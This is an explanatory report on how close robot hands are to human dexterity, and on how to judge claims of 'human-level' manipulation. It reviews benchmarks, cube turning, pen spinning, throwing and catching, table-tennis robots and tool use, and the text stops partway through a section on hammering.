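# Is robot manipulation approaching human dexterity? Evidence, benchmarks and the limits of reported milestones

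## What dexterity is and what "human-level" can mean

Robot manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects, has lagged behind the rest of robotics. Robots can now do backflips, but picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult", as Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI (2026). Genesis AI nonetheless announced "the first robotic brain to give robots human-level physical manipulation capabilities" in a press release, *GENE 26.5* (May 2026), with a video of robots cooking, pipetting and solving a Rubik's Cube. Whether that claim is true depends on how one measures skill with the hands and which human performance one uses as the standard.

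### Definitions of dexterity

*A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the medical notion of dexterity to work in the 1950s that separated fine dexterity (coordinated finger movements on small objects) from gross dexterity (movements of the whole hand and arm on larger ones). Researchers still test the two separately. One study of autism, *Abnormal Pressure Pain, Touch Sensitivity, Proprioception, and Manual Dexterity in Children*, tested fine dexterity with the Purdue Pegboard, in which the child uses only the thumb and index finger to put as many pins as possible into holes in 30 seconds. It tested gross dexterity with the Box and Block test, in which the child carries small cubes over a partition for a minute.

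Each of these tests yields a single number, which omits much of what dexterity involves. *A novel tablet-based application for assessment of manual dexterity and its components* divides dexterity into control of force, control of timing, independent movement of the fingers and the ability to perform sequences. *Validation of a graphic test to quantitatively assess the dominant hand dexterity* defines it more broadly, as the ability to solve "any motor task precisely, quickly, rationally and deftly", with flexibility when the surroundings change. No single performance can satisfy this definition, because it covers any motor task.

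Roboticists began from geometry instead. According to Liconti and colleagues, Mark Cutkosky argued in 1989 that dexterity depends on how freely a grasp lets the hand move an object and how large a space the fingers can reach. *Hands for Dexterous Manipulation and Robust Grasping* (Bicchi, 2000) defines a hand as dexterous if it can move an object from one position and orientation to any other within the hand's workspace, a definition that many later papers use.

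This definition can be used to calculate the minimum number of joints a dexterous hand needs. Suppose the fingertips are hard and neither roll nor slide on the object. Holding the object completely still then takes at least three fingers. When the object moves, each fingertip has to follow its contact point through three-dimensional space, which takes three independent joint motions per finger. The theoretical minimum is therefore nine joints, a result Bicchi credits to the engineer Kenneth Salisbury, whose own robot hand had nine.

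If the fingertips are soft and also resist twisting, the definition requires each finger to have at least four independent motions. Bicchi points out that the human hand then fails, because people constantly let objects twist and slip at their fingertips. If the definition is relaxed so that only the object's final position matters and not its path, a simple pair of pincers can pass by setting the object down and picking it up again at another angle. A standard that can exclude the human hand or admit pincers, depending on its assumptions, cannot settle whether a robot is as good as a person.

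Later work therefore judges dexterity by what a hand gets done. *A Compliant, Underactuated Hand for Robust Manipulation* (2013) puts it as "dexterous is as dexterous does". The hand in that paper had only five motors, yet it could lift tools off a flat surface, work the triggers of drills and flashlights, and pick up keys. Liconti and colleagues likewise score dexterity by how completely and how fast a hand does a set of tasks. Combined with the medical definitions, this view gives a usable definition of dexterity as the ability to move and use objects with the hand accurately, quickly and under changing conditions, measured by performance on tasks.

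### Why counting joints is not enough

A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint or mechanism can move. *Optimisation of Anthropomorphic Robot Hand Design Through Human Manual Dexterity Testing* (Farrugia and Saliba) counts 21 in the human hand, four for each finger and five for the thumb. The often-cited figure of about 27 adds six for the position and orientation of the whole hand. Robot makers advertise their hands' degrees of freedom prominently, and *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes adding more as the prevailing trend in hand design. But *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) notes that the most advanced robot hands, such as the Shadow Dexterous Hand, can already replicate the human number of fingers and degrees of freedom. Matching these numbers is not enough to establish human-level dexterity.

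Liconti and colleagues call such figures a hand's "potential", and their experiment shows that potential and performance are only loosely related. They locked some joints of one robot hand, the ORCA hand, to make four versions with 5 to 16 degrees of freedom. The same operator controlled every version through a motion-capture glove, with 20 recorded trials per task. Scores generally rose with the number of free joints, but unevenly. Handling chopsticks depended on the thumb or fingers being able to spread sideways. All four versions did about equally well at using scissors and unscrewing a thread. In grasping, adding a third finger helped a lot, but going from three fingers to five without the sideways motion helped little.

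Farrugia and Saliba tested how well people manage with fewer fingers by splinting the fingers of ten volunteers. With the ring and little fingers splinted, the volunteers moved an average of 24.5 blocks in 30 seconds, against 23.7 with a free hand. They placed and removed nine thin pegs in 19.3 seconds, against 19.5. Splinting the index and ring fingers instead raised the peg time to 28.1 seconds. The free-hand run always came first, so practice may have improved the splinted results. Blocks and pegs are also easy to handle, so the results don't show that people could do harder tasks, such as playing the guitar, without those two fingers. The robot maker Boston Dynamics used a similar test when designing a hand for factory work. According to New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, its staff bound their ring and little fingers for a day, found that they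 could do without the little finger, and dropped it from the hand of the company's Atlas robot.

### The parts of a robot that can fall short

Most robots that handle objects use a gripper, a simple tool at the end of the arm that usually has two opposing fingers. Grippers are cheap and robust, and they are the better choice for much factory work. The robot maker 1X, which sells a rival design, says a gripper can only "pick, place, push".

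An anthropomorphic hand has several jointed fingers and a thumb, like a human hand. It fits tools and handles made for people, and it allows in-hand manipulation, which means turning or shifting an object with the fingers without putting it down. However, it has more parts to control and repair, and its grip is often weaker.

Besides a hand, a robot needs sensors and a policy. The sensors, mostly cameras and joint sensors and sometimes touch pads, must detect where the object is and how it is moving. The policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns those readings into movements. Farrugia and Saliba make the same distinction in people, between the hand and the brain that controls it. For example, someone who picks up an egg already knows that it breaks easily.

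This is why a claim about a hand is weaker than a claim about a robot. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) says that the top robot hands "match, or surpass, the dexterity of a human hand". 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) makes a similar claim for the company's new hand and concludes that data is now the only barrier. Even if both are right about the hardware, a robot with a superb hand and a poor policy will still drop a cup. The links between the parts matter too. Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026) reports that when the same robot arms traced a 15-centimetre circle, they strayed by about 20 millimetres on average with the supplier's controller and by about 2 millimetres with the company's own. That difference is decisive for tasks such as threading a needle or capping a test tube.

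In teleoperation, a person rather than a policy controls the robot, using gloves, a headset or a matching control arm. This shows what the hardware can do under human control, though the result also depends on the interface. When Liconti and colleagues replaced the motion-capture glove with a headset that tracked the operator's hand, the same robot hand scored lower, mainly because the operator's thumb hid the other fingers from the headset.

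Teleoperation is also the usual source of training examples, the recorded performances from which a policy learns to imitate a task. But ROBOTERA (2026), a Chinese maker of robot hands, describes a system for collecting examples with no robot present, in which people do the task themselves while wearing a hand exoskeleton.

Sim-to-real training replaces much of the recording with practice in a physics simulation, where a policy can repeat a movement a vast number of times before it runs on a physical robot. The policy can fail on the robot if the simulation differs from the real world. Techno-Science's *This robot hand walks... like Thing from The Addams Family* describes a five-fingered hand from ETH Zurich that learned in simulation to walk on its fingertips. The physical hand got up after 21 of 25 falls, but each skill needed a separate program.

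A vision-language-action model is meant to provide one policy for many skills. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further to turn camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into movements. They hope that its general knowledge of towels will carry over to handling them. Genesis AI's model also uses touch and the robot's joint positions.

### Five questions for any claim

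1. Was the robot autonomous? When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, human operators were apparently controlling them remotely, according to Understanding AI. Autonomy can also be partial. In Genesis AI's Rubik's Cube clip a separate solving program chooses the moves, and the model carries them out. That is fair in a test of the fingers, so long as nobody credits the model with solving the puzzle.

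2. How often did it succeed? A video can show one success out of one attempt or out of fifty. Even a clean record proves less than it seems to, since a robot that fails one time in ten will manage twenty successes in a row about 12% of the time. Long tasks are harsher still. If a recipe has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to recover, it finishes the meal in only 36% of attempts. ROBOTERA reports overall success rates of 60%, 80% and 75% on three multi-step tasks, which makes its result less glamorous than a perfect clip and far more informative.

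3. How fast was it against a person? On a set of household chores, a Physical Intelligence robot took four to ten times as long as a human on almost every one, Understanding AI reports. Slowness need not be fatal. At a quarter of human speed, a robot that ran day and night would do six hours of human work; at a tenth, less than two and a half. The choice of human reference matters as well, because a person who works through a teleoperated robot is usually much slower than the same person with bare hands, and so an easier opponent.

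4. Did the skill transfer? Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Many older robot performances failed when the lighting changed. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, considers new backgrounds basically solved, at least for his own company, but gave Understanding AI a harder case: a robot has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip, and then someone hands it one with buckles.

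5. How long did it run unaided? The Hindustan Times article contrasts doing a task once with doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Some machines are nowhere near that. Operators of the Unitree G1, a common humanoid robot, get five to 15 minutes of work from it before it needs ten minutes to cool. Quiet human help, such as putting a dropped object back on the table, belongs under this question too.

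Genesis AI does well on only some of these. It labels its clips as autonomous and at real speed. But for most of the difficult skills, the model first needed up to an hour of robot data on the same task, so the clips are weak evidence of transfer. The press release gives no success rates.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

Even good answers to all five questions would not settle what a "human-level" robot is equal to. Towel folding shows how much the possible meanings differ.

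The narrowest meaning of "human-level" is equality on one fixed task. For example, a person and a robot could each fold the same cotton bath towel fifty times, starting with it flat on the same table, and be compared on time, failures and neatness. Matching the person would be a real achievement. Five years ago, getting a robot to fold a shirt seemed close to impossible, and Understanding AI now calls it mundane. But machines have long beaten people at narrow tasks. Bicchi wrote in 2000 that artificial hands could be stronger or faster than human ones, and that the human hand was unequaled only across "a sufficiently broad scope of manipulation tasks".

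A more demanding meaning is that the robot matches a person across the variety a task has in everyday life. Towels come out of the dryer in a heap. One is damp, another has a sock inside it, a third is wider than the robot's reach, and the only free surface is an unmade bed. A person hardly notices that these are different problems. In *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, Ryu, Ahn and Cho sort manipulation into five kinds of skill: finding a grip that holds, placing contact accurately, timing, sensing force, and recovering when a step fails. They say that lifting a box off a shelf needs one of these skills and folding clothes needs all five. They run a company that promotes its own dexterity test, so they have an interest in the scheme, but it explains why a small change in the towel can make a robot fail at a task it seemed to do expertly a minute earlier. A fair test would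 use towels and rooms that nobody used in training, and would count the bad cases along with the rest.

"Human-level" can also mean able to take over a worker's job. An attendant in a hotel laundry folds towels for much of the day, but also empties the dryers, sets stained towels aside, notices when a floor is running short and frees the trolley when a wheel jams. A robot that replaced the attendant would have to do all of this, or enough that nobody had to stay to do the rest, for whole shifts and at a cost the hotel would accept. Historically, the price of the robot itself has been well under half the cost of deploying it.

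Machines can eliminate human work without approaching human dexterity, so these meanings do not quite form a ranking with the job at the top. For example, a laundry can buy towels in a single size and have a special-purpose machine fold them. This fits Bicchi's observation that simple devices often beat human-like hands wherever engineers can redesign the surroundings. A robot that matched people on every towel in every house, meanwhile, could still leave the attendant's job unchanged if it needed a technician twice a shift.

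## Experiments on spinning and turning objects in the hand, and which came first

People often turn objects in their fingers, for example to fit a key into a lock or point a screwdriver at a screw. This is hard for a robot because some fingers have to let go and find a new hold while the others keep the object from falling. Roboticists have studied the skill for decades, mostly with cubes and pens. They use a cube to test whether a hand can reach a requested orientation, and a pen to test speed and coordination, because only the fingers turning the pen hold it up.

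### How a policy learns to turn an object

The usual method today starts with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the policy takes in the state of the hand and the object and outputs a small movement for each joint. A physics simulator computes the result, and a formula called the reward scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely.

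Someone has to write the reward. For a simulated hand spinning a pen, Charlesworth and Montana (2020), in *Solving Challenging Dexterous Manipulation Tasks With Trajectory Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning*, used

*r* = *ω* − 15 |*b* − *t*|

where *ω* is the speed at which the pen rotates, and *b* and *t* are the heights of its two ends. The first term rewards spinning and the second takes points away when the pen tilts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"*, tried leaving out a similar penalty. The simulated spins looked much the same at first glance, but the pen tipped at certain points in the turn, and such motions barely ever worked on a real hand.

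The starting position also matters, because a pen placed in a random position falls, whereas a cube can rest on the palm while the policy tries different movements. When Wang and colleagues started every attempt from the same grasp, the simulated fingers never let go of the pen, so it could not get past one turn. They then used six starting grasps modelled on the stages of a human spin, and the policy learned "finger gaiting", in which one finger at a time lifts off and takes a new hold.

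*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's cube-turning hand had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Researchers use domain randomization to keep a policy from depending on the simulator's errors in modeling friction, weight and the motors. They vary the simulated physics and the look of the scene between attempts, so that only a policy that works across the whole range scores well.

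OpenAI's team tested how varying the training images affected the network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. After training on unvaried images, the network was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. After training on varied images, it was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. The team also automated the choice of how much to vary the simulation, using a program that starts from a single simulated environment and widens the range of variation as the policy improves.

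The policy also kept a memory from one step to the next, which let it adjust to the cube it was holding. In simulated trials, turning the cube over took about 4 seconds once the policy had adjusted, roughly 1.6 seconds less than on the first try. When the researchers wiped the memory halfway through, the times jumped and then fell again.

A real robot also gets less information from its sensors than a simulator can provide. The simulator holds the exact position and speed of the object at every moment, whereas the robot has a camera view partly blocked by its fingers. Learning to interpret that view while also learning to move is very slow. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits the job between two policies. The "teacher" learns by reinforcement from the full simulated state. The "student" gets only the inputs a real robot would have, a depth camera's image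 and the joint positions, and learns to copy the teacher's movements. Copying is much easier than trial and error because the teacher provides an action to match at every step.

In the common version of this method, the student controls the simulated hand while the teacher supplies the correct movement for each situation that results, so the student also practices recovering from its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that training would have taken more than 20 days because of the time needed to generate camera images. They made the process five times faster by training the student first on 3D point clouds computed without rendering any images, then on rendered ones.

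The student then runs on the physical hand. Chen and colleagues' student issued commands 12 times a second. Wang and colleagues' policy sent each joint 20 target positions a second, and a simple controller running 333 times a second converted them into motor force. If a policy works without any training on the real robot, roboticists call the result "zero-shot".

### Turning a cube

OpenAI first used large-scale randomized simulation on a real hand in 2018, turning a plain block in a palm-up Shadow Dexterous Hand. The hand had to bring the block within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a randomly chosen orientation, after which it was given another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50 successes. The policy averaged 18.8 successes in a row, with a median of 13. If every turn was equally likely to fail, that is a success rate of about 95% per turn.

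A year later Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again on their updated equipment, and it averaged 4.0 successes. They attribute the drop to changes in the hand and the simulation since 2018. A success rate like this one depends on the particular robot and its condition, and it can fall even if the policy stays the same. Their best new policy, trained with the automatic randomization, averaged 32 successes over ten trials, with a median of 42.

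They then gave the hand a Rubik's Cube. As in Genesis AI's later clip, a separate program chose the moves, in this case the Kociemba solver. The policy turned only the top face, so to turn any other face, the hand first rolled the cube to bring that face to the top. The achievement was turning one layer of a stiff, slippery object with the fingers without dropping it or jamming the other layers.

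In the measured trials, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which takes the same kind and number of movements as solving it. The full sequence had 17 flips of the cube and 26 quarter turns, the most that any Rubik's Cube needs. Almost all need fewer. The best policy completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials. It completed at least the first half, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns, in 6 of 10.

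With only ten trials, two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at the 95% confidence level. The individual movements were more reliable than the low score suggests, because a hand that finishes 43 steps 20% of the time needs to get each step right about 96% of the time.

Those results depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the policy got the angles from cameras instead, it reached the halfway mark in 20% of trials and never finished. Even then, the team had cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the camera images showed how far a face had turned. The hand worked inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked the fingertips. Training used 64 graphics processors and about 29,000 processor cores for several months.

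The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, though nobody counted the failures. This is decent evidence that the policy was not replaying a memorized routine, but it doesn't show whether the policy could handle other objects, because it had only ever handled a Rubik's Cube.

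Later researchers worked on this limitation and on the cost. Chen and colleagues put the price of a Shadow Hand at more than $100,000. They built their own system for under $5,000, using three or four simple fingers and a single ordinary depth camera. They trained one policy on 150 shapes and pointed the hand downwards, with no palm underneath to catch a dropped object.

With a table under the object and soft fingertips, the three-fingered version came within 0.4 radians of the target in 79% of tests on shapes from the training set and 55% of tests on five new shapes. In simulation, the figures were 96% and 85%. Poor transfer to new shapes and an imperfect simulation thus both lowered the success rate. Many of the worst errors came from stopping at the wrong moment. One object looked nearly symmetrical to the camera, and the hand often left it about 180 degrees from the target.

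Without the table, the task was much harder. In 56% of trials, the four-fingered hand dropped a duck-shaped object that was not in the training set. When it kept hold, it got within 0.4 radians of the target orientation 75% of the time, so it succeeded in about a third of all attempts. Three years later, *DexReMoE* (2025), which presents a system that combines specialist policies for different shapes, still called turning complex shapes in the hand "an outstanding challenge".

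In spring 2026 the Canadian robot company Sanctuary AI released a video of its hydraulic hand turning a lettered cube to ten requested orientations in a row. The hand has 21 degrees of freedom, according to The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI's robotic hand demonstrates zero-shot in-hand manipulation* (2026). The company trained the policy entirely in simulation, and the fingertips held the cube without help from the palm.

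Ten turns in a row is fewer than OpenAI's average in 2018, but OpenAI's hand had its palm under the block. Holding a cube at the fingertips is harder, so the video may well show a better hand and policy. It's hard to tell how much better, because Sanctuary AI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or how close to the target counted as a success. A policy that gets each turn right 95% of the time will manage ten in a row in 60% of attempts. At 80%, it will do so in 11% of attempts, which is still often enough to get a successful run on video by trying repeatedly.

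### Spinning a pen

Robots were spinning pens well before these experiments. Researchers in Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo wanted a robot that moved too fast for people to see. *High-speed Robot* (Ishikawa, Namiki and colleagues, 2011) describes the hand they built around small, powerful motors developed in 2002. The hand had only three fingers and eight degrees of freedom, but its joints could close through 180 degrees in a tenth of a second.

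In *Dynamic Pen Spinning Using a High-speed Multifingered Hand with High-speed Tactile Sensor* (2006), Ishihara, Namiki and colleagues gave this hand touch sensors that took more than 1,000 readings a second and used them to control a spinning pen. Engineers worked out the control rules themselves instead of training a network. An MIT slide titled *Where we are today* gives this result as an example of manipulation "at, and beyond, human levels in specialized domains", so claims of human-level robot hands are not new. By 2009, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Lightning-fast robot hand* (2009), the laboratory was showing a video at a major robotics conference of the hand spinning a pen, throwing a ball and tying knots.

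In the 2006 spin, at least one of the robot's fingers was touching the pen at all times, whereas in the usual human trick, the "normal", a person flicks the pen around the thumb and catches it after one turn. Nakatani and Yamakawa, the Tokyo laboratory's successors, worked on this version in 2023 in *Dynamic Manipulation Like Normal-type Pen Spinning by a High-speed Robot Hand*, starting from equations for the pen's flight. Two fingers spin the upright pen and release it. The pen rises, lands on the upper finger and swings round that finger for the last quarter turn. Because the pen loses speed when it lands, the equations give the minimum finger speed that leaves it enough energy to finish the turn.

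A camera measured the pen's angle every 2 milliseconds, and the controller used these measurements to time the hand's closing. The pen made a single turn in about 0.42 seconds. Nakatani and Yamakawa give no success rate. Their "pen" was a 35-centimetre styrene rod that weighed 2 grams and had reflective tape on its ends. They acknowledge that a rod this long is easier to catch than a real pen.

In 2020, Charlesworth and Montana trained a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a pen. They began with a planner that tries many random variations on a sequence of movements, keeps the best ones and varies those again. It did only moderately well with the pen, because it could plan only about 25 steps ahead and missed strategies whose benefits came later. They therefore recorded the planner's attempts and started many of the reinforcement-learning runs from positions in those recordings. The resulting policy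 could spin the pen "quickly and indefinitely", which they note most people find difficult.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to write the reward. Given the simulator's code and a description of the task, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward programs, and the team trained a policy with each. GPT-4 then revised the best program using statistics from the training, repeating the process for five rounds. For pen spinning, the team first trained a simulated Shadow Hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then to pass through a sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The hand could then spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained on spinning without the first stage never completed a single cycle.

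Eureka trained a simulated robotic hand to do pen-spinning tricks. The experiment compared training methods with one another and did not test any human spinners. NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked, announced that the hand had learned the tricks "for the first time as well as a human can". Popular Science's *Watch what happens when AI teaches a robot 'hand' to twirl a pen* judged from the video that the tricks would rival those of very dexterous people. The "human-level" in Eureka's full title refers to writing rewards, where GPT-4's programs beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

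In 2024, Wang and colleagues showed a large gap between spinning a pen in simulation and spinning one with a real hand. They used an Allegro Hand, a commercial model with four fingers and 16 degrees of freedom, and first tried the teacher-student method, which failed. A student with camera input did reasonably well in simulation, but on the real hand it typically turned the pen 90 degrees and dropped it. A student given only joint positions could not learn the task even in simulation.

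They worked around this by using the teacher as a source of recordings. They saved 15 of its longest simulated spins and played the joint movements back on the real hand without feedback. Many replays failed, but they kept those that took the pen through more than a full turn, until they had 15 for each of three objects. Separately, they trained a student on a large set of the teacher's simulated movements, with only joint positions as input, and then fine-tuned it on the 45 real recordings. Training with both stages gave a higher success rate than either alone on nine of ten objects.

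The final policy used no camera and no touch sensors. Its success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across ten objects, seven of which were not used in the real recordings. However, "success" meant only a rotation of at least 180 degrees. Some runs turned the object several times, but the average rotation for each object was between 155 and 265 degrees, less than one full turn. The policy dropped objects too often to have mastered pen spinning by human standards.

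By late 2026, pen spinning was one exercise among several. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) includes it among eight simulated tasks, along with spinning a plate and turning a nut on a bolt. Nakatani and Yamakawa concede that spinning a pen may have no practical use, though Wang and colleagues note that hammers and screwdrivers have a similar shape.

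*Rapid Learning of Dexterous In-Hand Pen Writing through Real-Time Jacobian Estimation* (2026) reports a real anthropomorphic hand that writes letters with finger movements alone, while the arm only carries it from one letter to the next. The method needs no simulation and no training examples. The controller estimates from camera images how each motor command shifts the pen, and keeps updating the estimate as it writes. This shows that sim-to-real training is not the only way to get skilled finger movement, though writing is slower and steadier than spinning, so fast tricks may still need simulation.

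### What a "first" depends on

Ma and colleagues wrote that their simulated Shadow Hand spun a pen "for the first time", but Charlesworth and Montana had reported a simulated Shadow Hand doing so three years earlier. Eureka's reference list includes neither that paper nor the Tokyo work from 2006. Ma and colleagues could fairly make the narrower claim that nobody had done it with rewards written by a language model, or perhaps in the particular spinning patterns they chose. NVIDIA's version of the claim omitted the word "simulated", which made it even harder to defend because a physical robot had spun a pen 17 years earlier.

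The answer to "which robot spun a pen first?" changes with each condition one adds:

| What counts as pen spinning | Earliest example among these works | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A physical hand turns a long object with its fingers | R. Fearing's experiment with a wooden block, 1986 | High speed, learning |
| A physical hand spins a pen at high speed | Ishihara and colleagues, 2006 | Learning, release and catch |
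| A simulated hand learns to spin a pen | Charlesworth and Montana, 2020 | A physical hand |
| A physical hand flicks a pen round once and catches it | Nakatani and Yamakawa, 2023 | Learning, repeated turns, a success rate |
| A simulated hand learns from rewards written by a language model | Ma and colleagues, 2023 | A physical hand |
| A physical hand learns to spin several pen-like objects | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | An average of one full turn |

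Of these conditions, using a real hand matters a great deal, because policies that did well in simulation did badly on Wang and colleagues' hardware. It matters less than it may seem whether the skill is learned or scripted. *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation* (2022) describes a soft hand that turns a cube by running through a fixed series of poses. This works if the cube starts in a suitable place, but fails if, for example, the cube is too close to the fingertips.

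Wang and colleagues' own results support this. On three of the new objects, blind replay of recorded movements succeeded almost as often as the learned policy (78% against 81% on one of them) when tests began from the replay's own starting positions. When the researchers started from randomly chosen grasps, the learned policy did better than replay by 22 to 40 percentage points. So the learned policy's advantage is that it copes with variety, which a test that always begins the same way will hardly show.

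Some results also depend on special equipment. The Tokyo spin of 2023 needed a high-speed camera and reflective tape, and OpenAI's two complete Rubik's Cube runs needed sensors inside the cube. A later team that does the same with one cheap camera has achieved something new, even though it will look like a repeat on video. So has a team that repeats a one-off success a hundred times and publishes the failures.

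A claim to be first is also only as reliable as the search of earlier work behind it. Wang and colleagues looked back as far as 1986 and claimed only that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first learning-based system to spin pen-like objects continuously in the real world. Their conclusion is less careful and calls it "the first learning-based approach for spinning pen-like objects". Without the words "in the real world", Charlesworth and Montana, whose work they cite, were first.

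## Experiments on throwing, catching and using tools

The cubes and pens in the previous experiments were light and touched only the hand, whereas a hammer has to hit something. To drive a nail, a robot must get its fingers around a thin handle lying flat on a bench, lift the hammer, and turn it until the head faces the nail. It must then swing the hammer and keep hold of it when the blow twists the handle. Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) point out in *SimToolReal* that a gripper does this badly, because it touches the handle on only two sides and relies mainly on friction to resist the twist.

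Speed makes the task harder. A robot can lift a cup so slowly that the cup's inertia hardly matters, but it has to swing a hammer fast because the energy of a blow rises with the square of the speed. The hammer's head is heavy and far from the grip, so it lags when the hand speeds up and keeps going when the hand stops.

Throwing involves no impact, but the hand must let go at the right moment. Timing matters less when picking up a cup, which a robot can still do if it closes its fingers 10 milliseconds late. Suppose a hand at the end of a 70-centimetre arm swings upwards at 5 metres a second and is meant to release a ball at 30 degrees above the horizontal. If the fingers open 10 milliseconds late, the ball leaves about 4 degrees too steeply, and that error alone carries it about 16 centimetres past a target level with the release point.

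### Throwing and catching

Many robots that learned to throw had no fingers, which avoided the problem of timing the release. *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a robot's arm and gripper are often not synchronized, so researchers put the object in a cup or rested it loosely on the end of the arm, and it flew off when the arm braked. The University of Tokyo's high-speed hand, by contrast, threw a ball with its fingers in the laboratory's 2009 video.

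A more recent approach measures the delay and corrects for it. In *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing* (2026), an Allegro Hand, the same model of hand that Wang and colleagues used for pen spinning, throws two objects held in its fingertips. The researchers used a force sensor to measure how long the fingers take to release an object, then sent the command to open that much earlier. Some throws still missed, mainly because the calculation treats release as instantaneous, while real objects slide and pivot against the fingers as they leave. *FlipItRight* (2026), on throwing objects so that they land in a chosen pose, keeps the hand's velocity roughly constant around release, so that a small timing error has less effect.

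If a hand closes too early during a catch, the object hits the knuckles, and if it closes too late, the object bounces out of the palm. In *DyDexHandover* (2025), a simulated humanoid threw objects from one hand to the other, using a single camera on its head. It caught nine familiar objects 98% to 100% of the time and nine new ones 40% to 98% of the time. One new object hit the catching palm on every throw, but the hand held on to it in only 48% of attempts, so the policy had learned to position the hand but had trouble closing it on an unfamiliar shape.

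Success rates are lower on physical robots. *Catch It All!* (2026) trained a policy in simulation and tested it on real objects not used in training, including soft ones that the simulator could not represent. The policy succeeded in 38.9% of underhand catch attempts and 36.1% of overhand ones. An expert teleoperating the robot made 3 catches in 44 attempts, or 6.8%. The operator's low score partly reflects the slow interface, which updated 15 times a second. An object flying at 5 metres a second travels 33 centimetres between updates.

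### Table tennis against professionals

Table tennis lets researchers compare robots directly with skilled people. Sony AI's robot Ace is an arm that slides on rails beside the table and hits the ball with an ordinary racket. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). The elite players had more than ten years' experience and had played in regional or national championships in Japan. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won 7 of 13 individual games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals.

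When these results appeared in *Nature* a year later, Sony AI (2026) called Ace "the first robot to beat elite human players in competitive physical sport". By then the team had improved the robot considerably, with stronger motors, larger neural networks and training data from its earlier matches. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight ranked professionals between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them. It won every match against Miu Hirano, a former world number 5, and Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th. It won one match in three against a man whose best ranking was 99th, and none against another whose best was 296th. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

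Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that Ace beat eight of nine professionals, apparently because they count one woman twice, once for each day she played. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, and the matches were only best of three games. The players were also facing Ace for the first time, while Ace had already trained on shots by other professionals. Even so, beating seven professionals is a strong result, and few other robot experiments use a human benchmark nearly as demanding.

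Ace's serve is also comparable to a professional's. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) reports that the robot won between 51.5% and 58.7% of the points it served in April 2026, compared with about 53% for human professionals playing one another. These figures don't isolate the quality of the serve, because a player who is stronger in rallies will also win more of those points.

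Ace has some physical advantages over a person. It has no legs to keep balanced and uses nine cameras around the table, according to Semafor's *Robot beats elite human players at table tennis*. Humanoid robots have to balance. The one in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 balls and sustained a 106-shot rally with a person, though a friendly rally is much easier than a match. Many humanoids also use external vision systems. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the table-tennis robots relied entirely on ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

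Ace has no hand, so its results are not evidence about robot hands. A rigid holder grips the racket, and a small cup tosses the ball for the serve, much as in the older throwing robots. The racket can't slip, and Ace never has to pick it up or change its grip. Mukai and colleagues measured a top racket speed of 22 metres a second and a full stroke every 0.8 seconds. Ace's results show that robots can swing a tool as fast and accurately as an expert, but not whether a robot's fingers could hold the tool during the swing.

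### Following a hammer's path

Kedia and colleagues tested a robot's use of its fingers. Its five-fingered hand had 22 degrees of freedom, and its arm had seven. They treat any use of a tool as a series of poses (positions and orientations) that the tool should pass through. For hammering, the hammer should rise from the table, turn 90 degrees, move above a nail and swing down three times.

A person provides the poses by doing the task once in front of a depth camera. Software builds a 3D model of the hammer from the first frame of the video. The user clicks on the handle and the head to identify which part the robot should hold. A tracking program then follows the hammer through the video and keeps three poses per second. Because the robot copies the movement of the hammer rather than the person's hand, it can use whatever grip suits its fingers.

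The policy that follows these poses trained entirely in simulation and never practised with a model of any real tool. It practised on thousands of random objects, each made of a handle and a head in the shape of a box or a rounded cylinder. It had to lift each object and move it to one random pose after another. The distance between the tool and its goal is

*d* = max |*oᵢ* − *gᵢ*|

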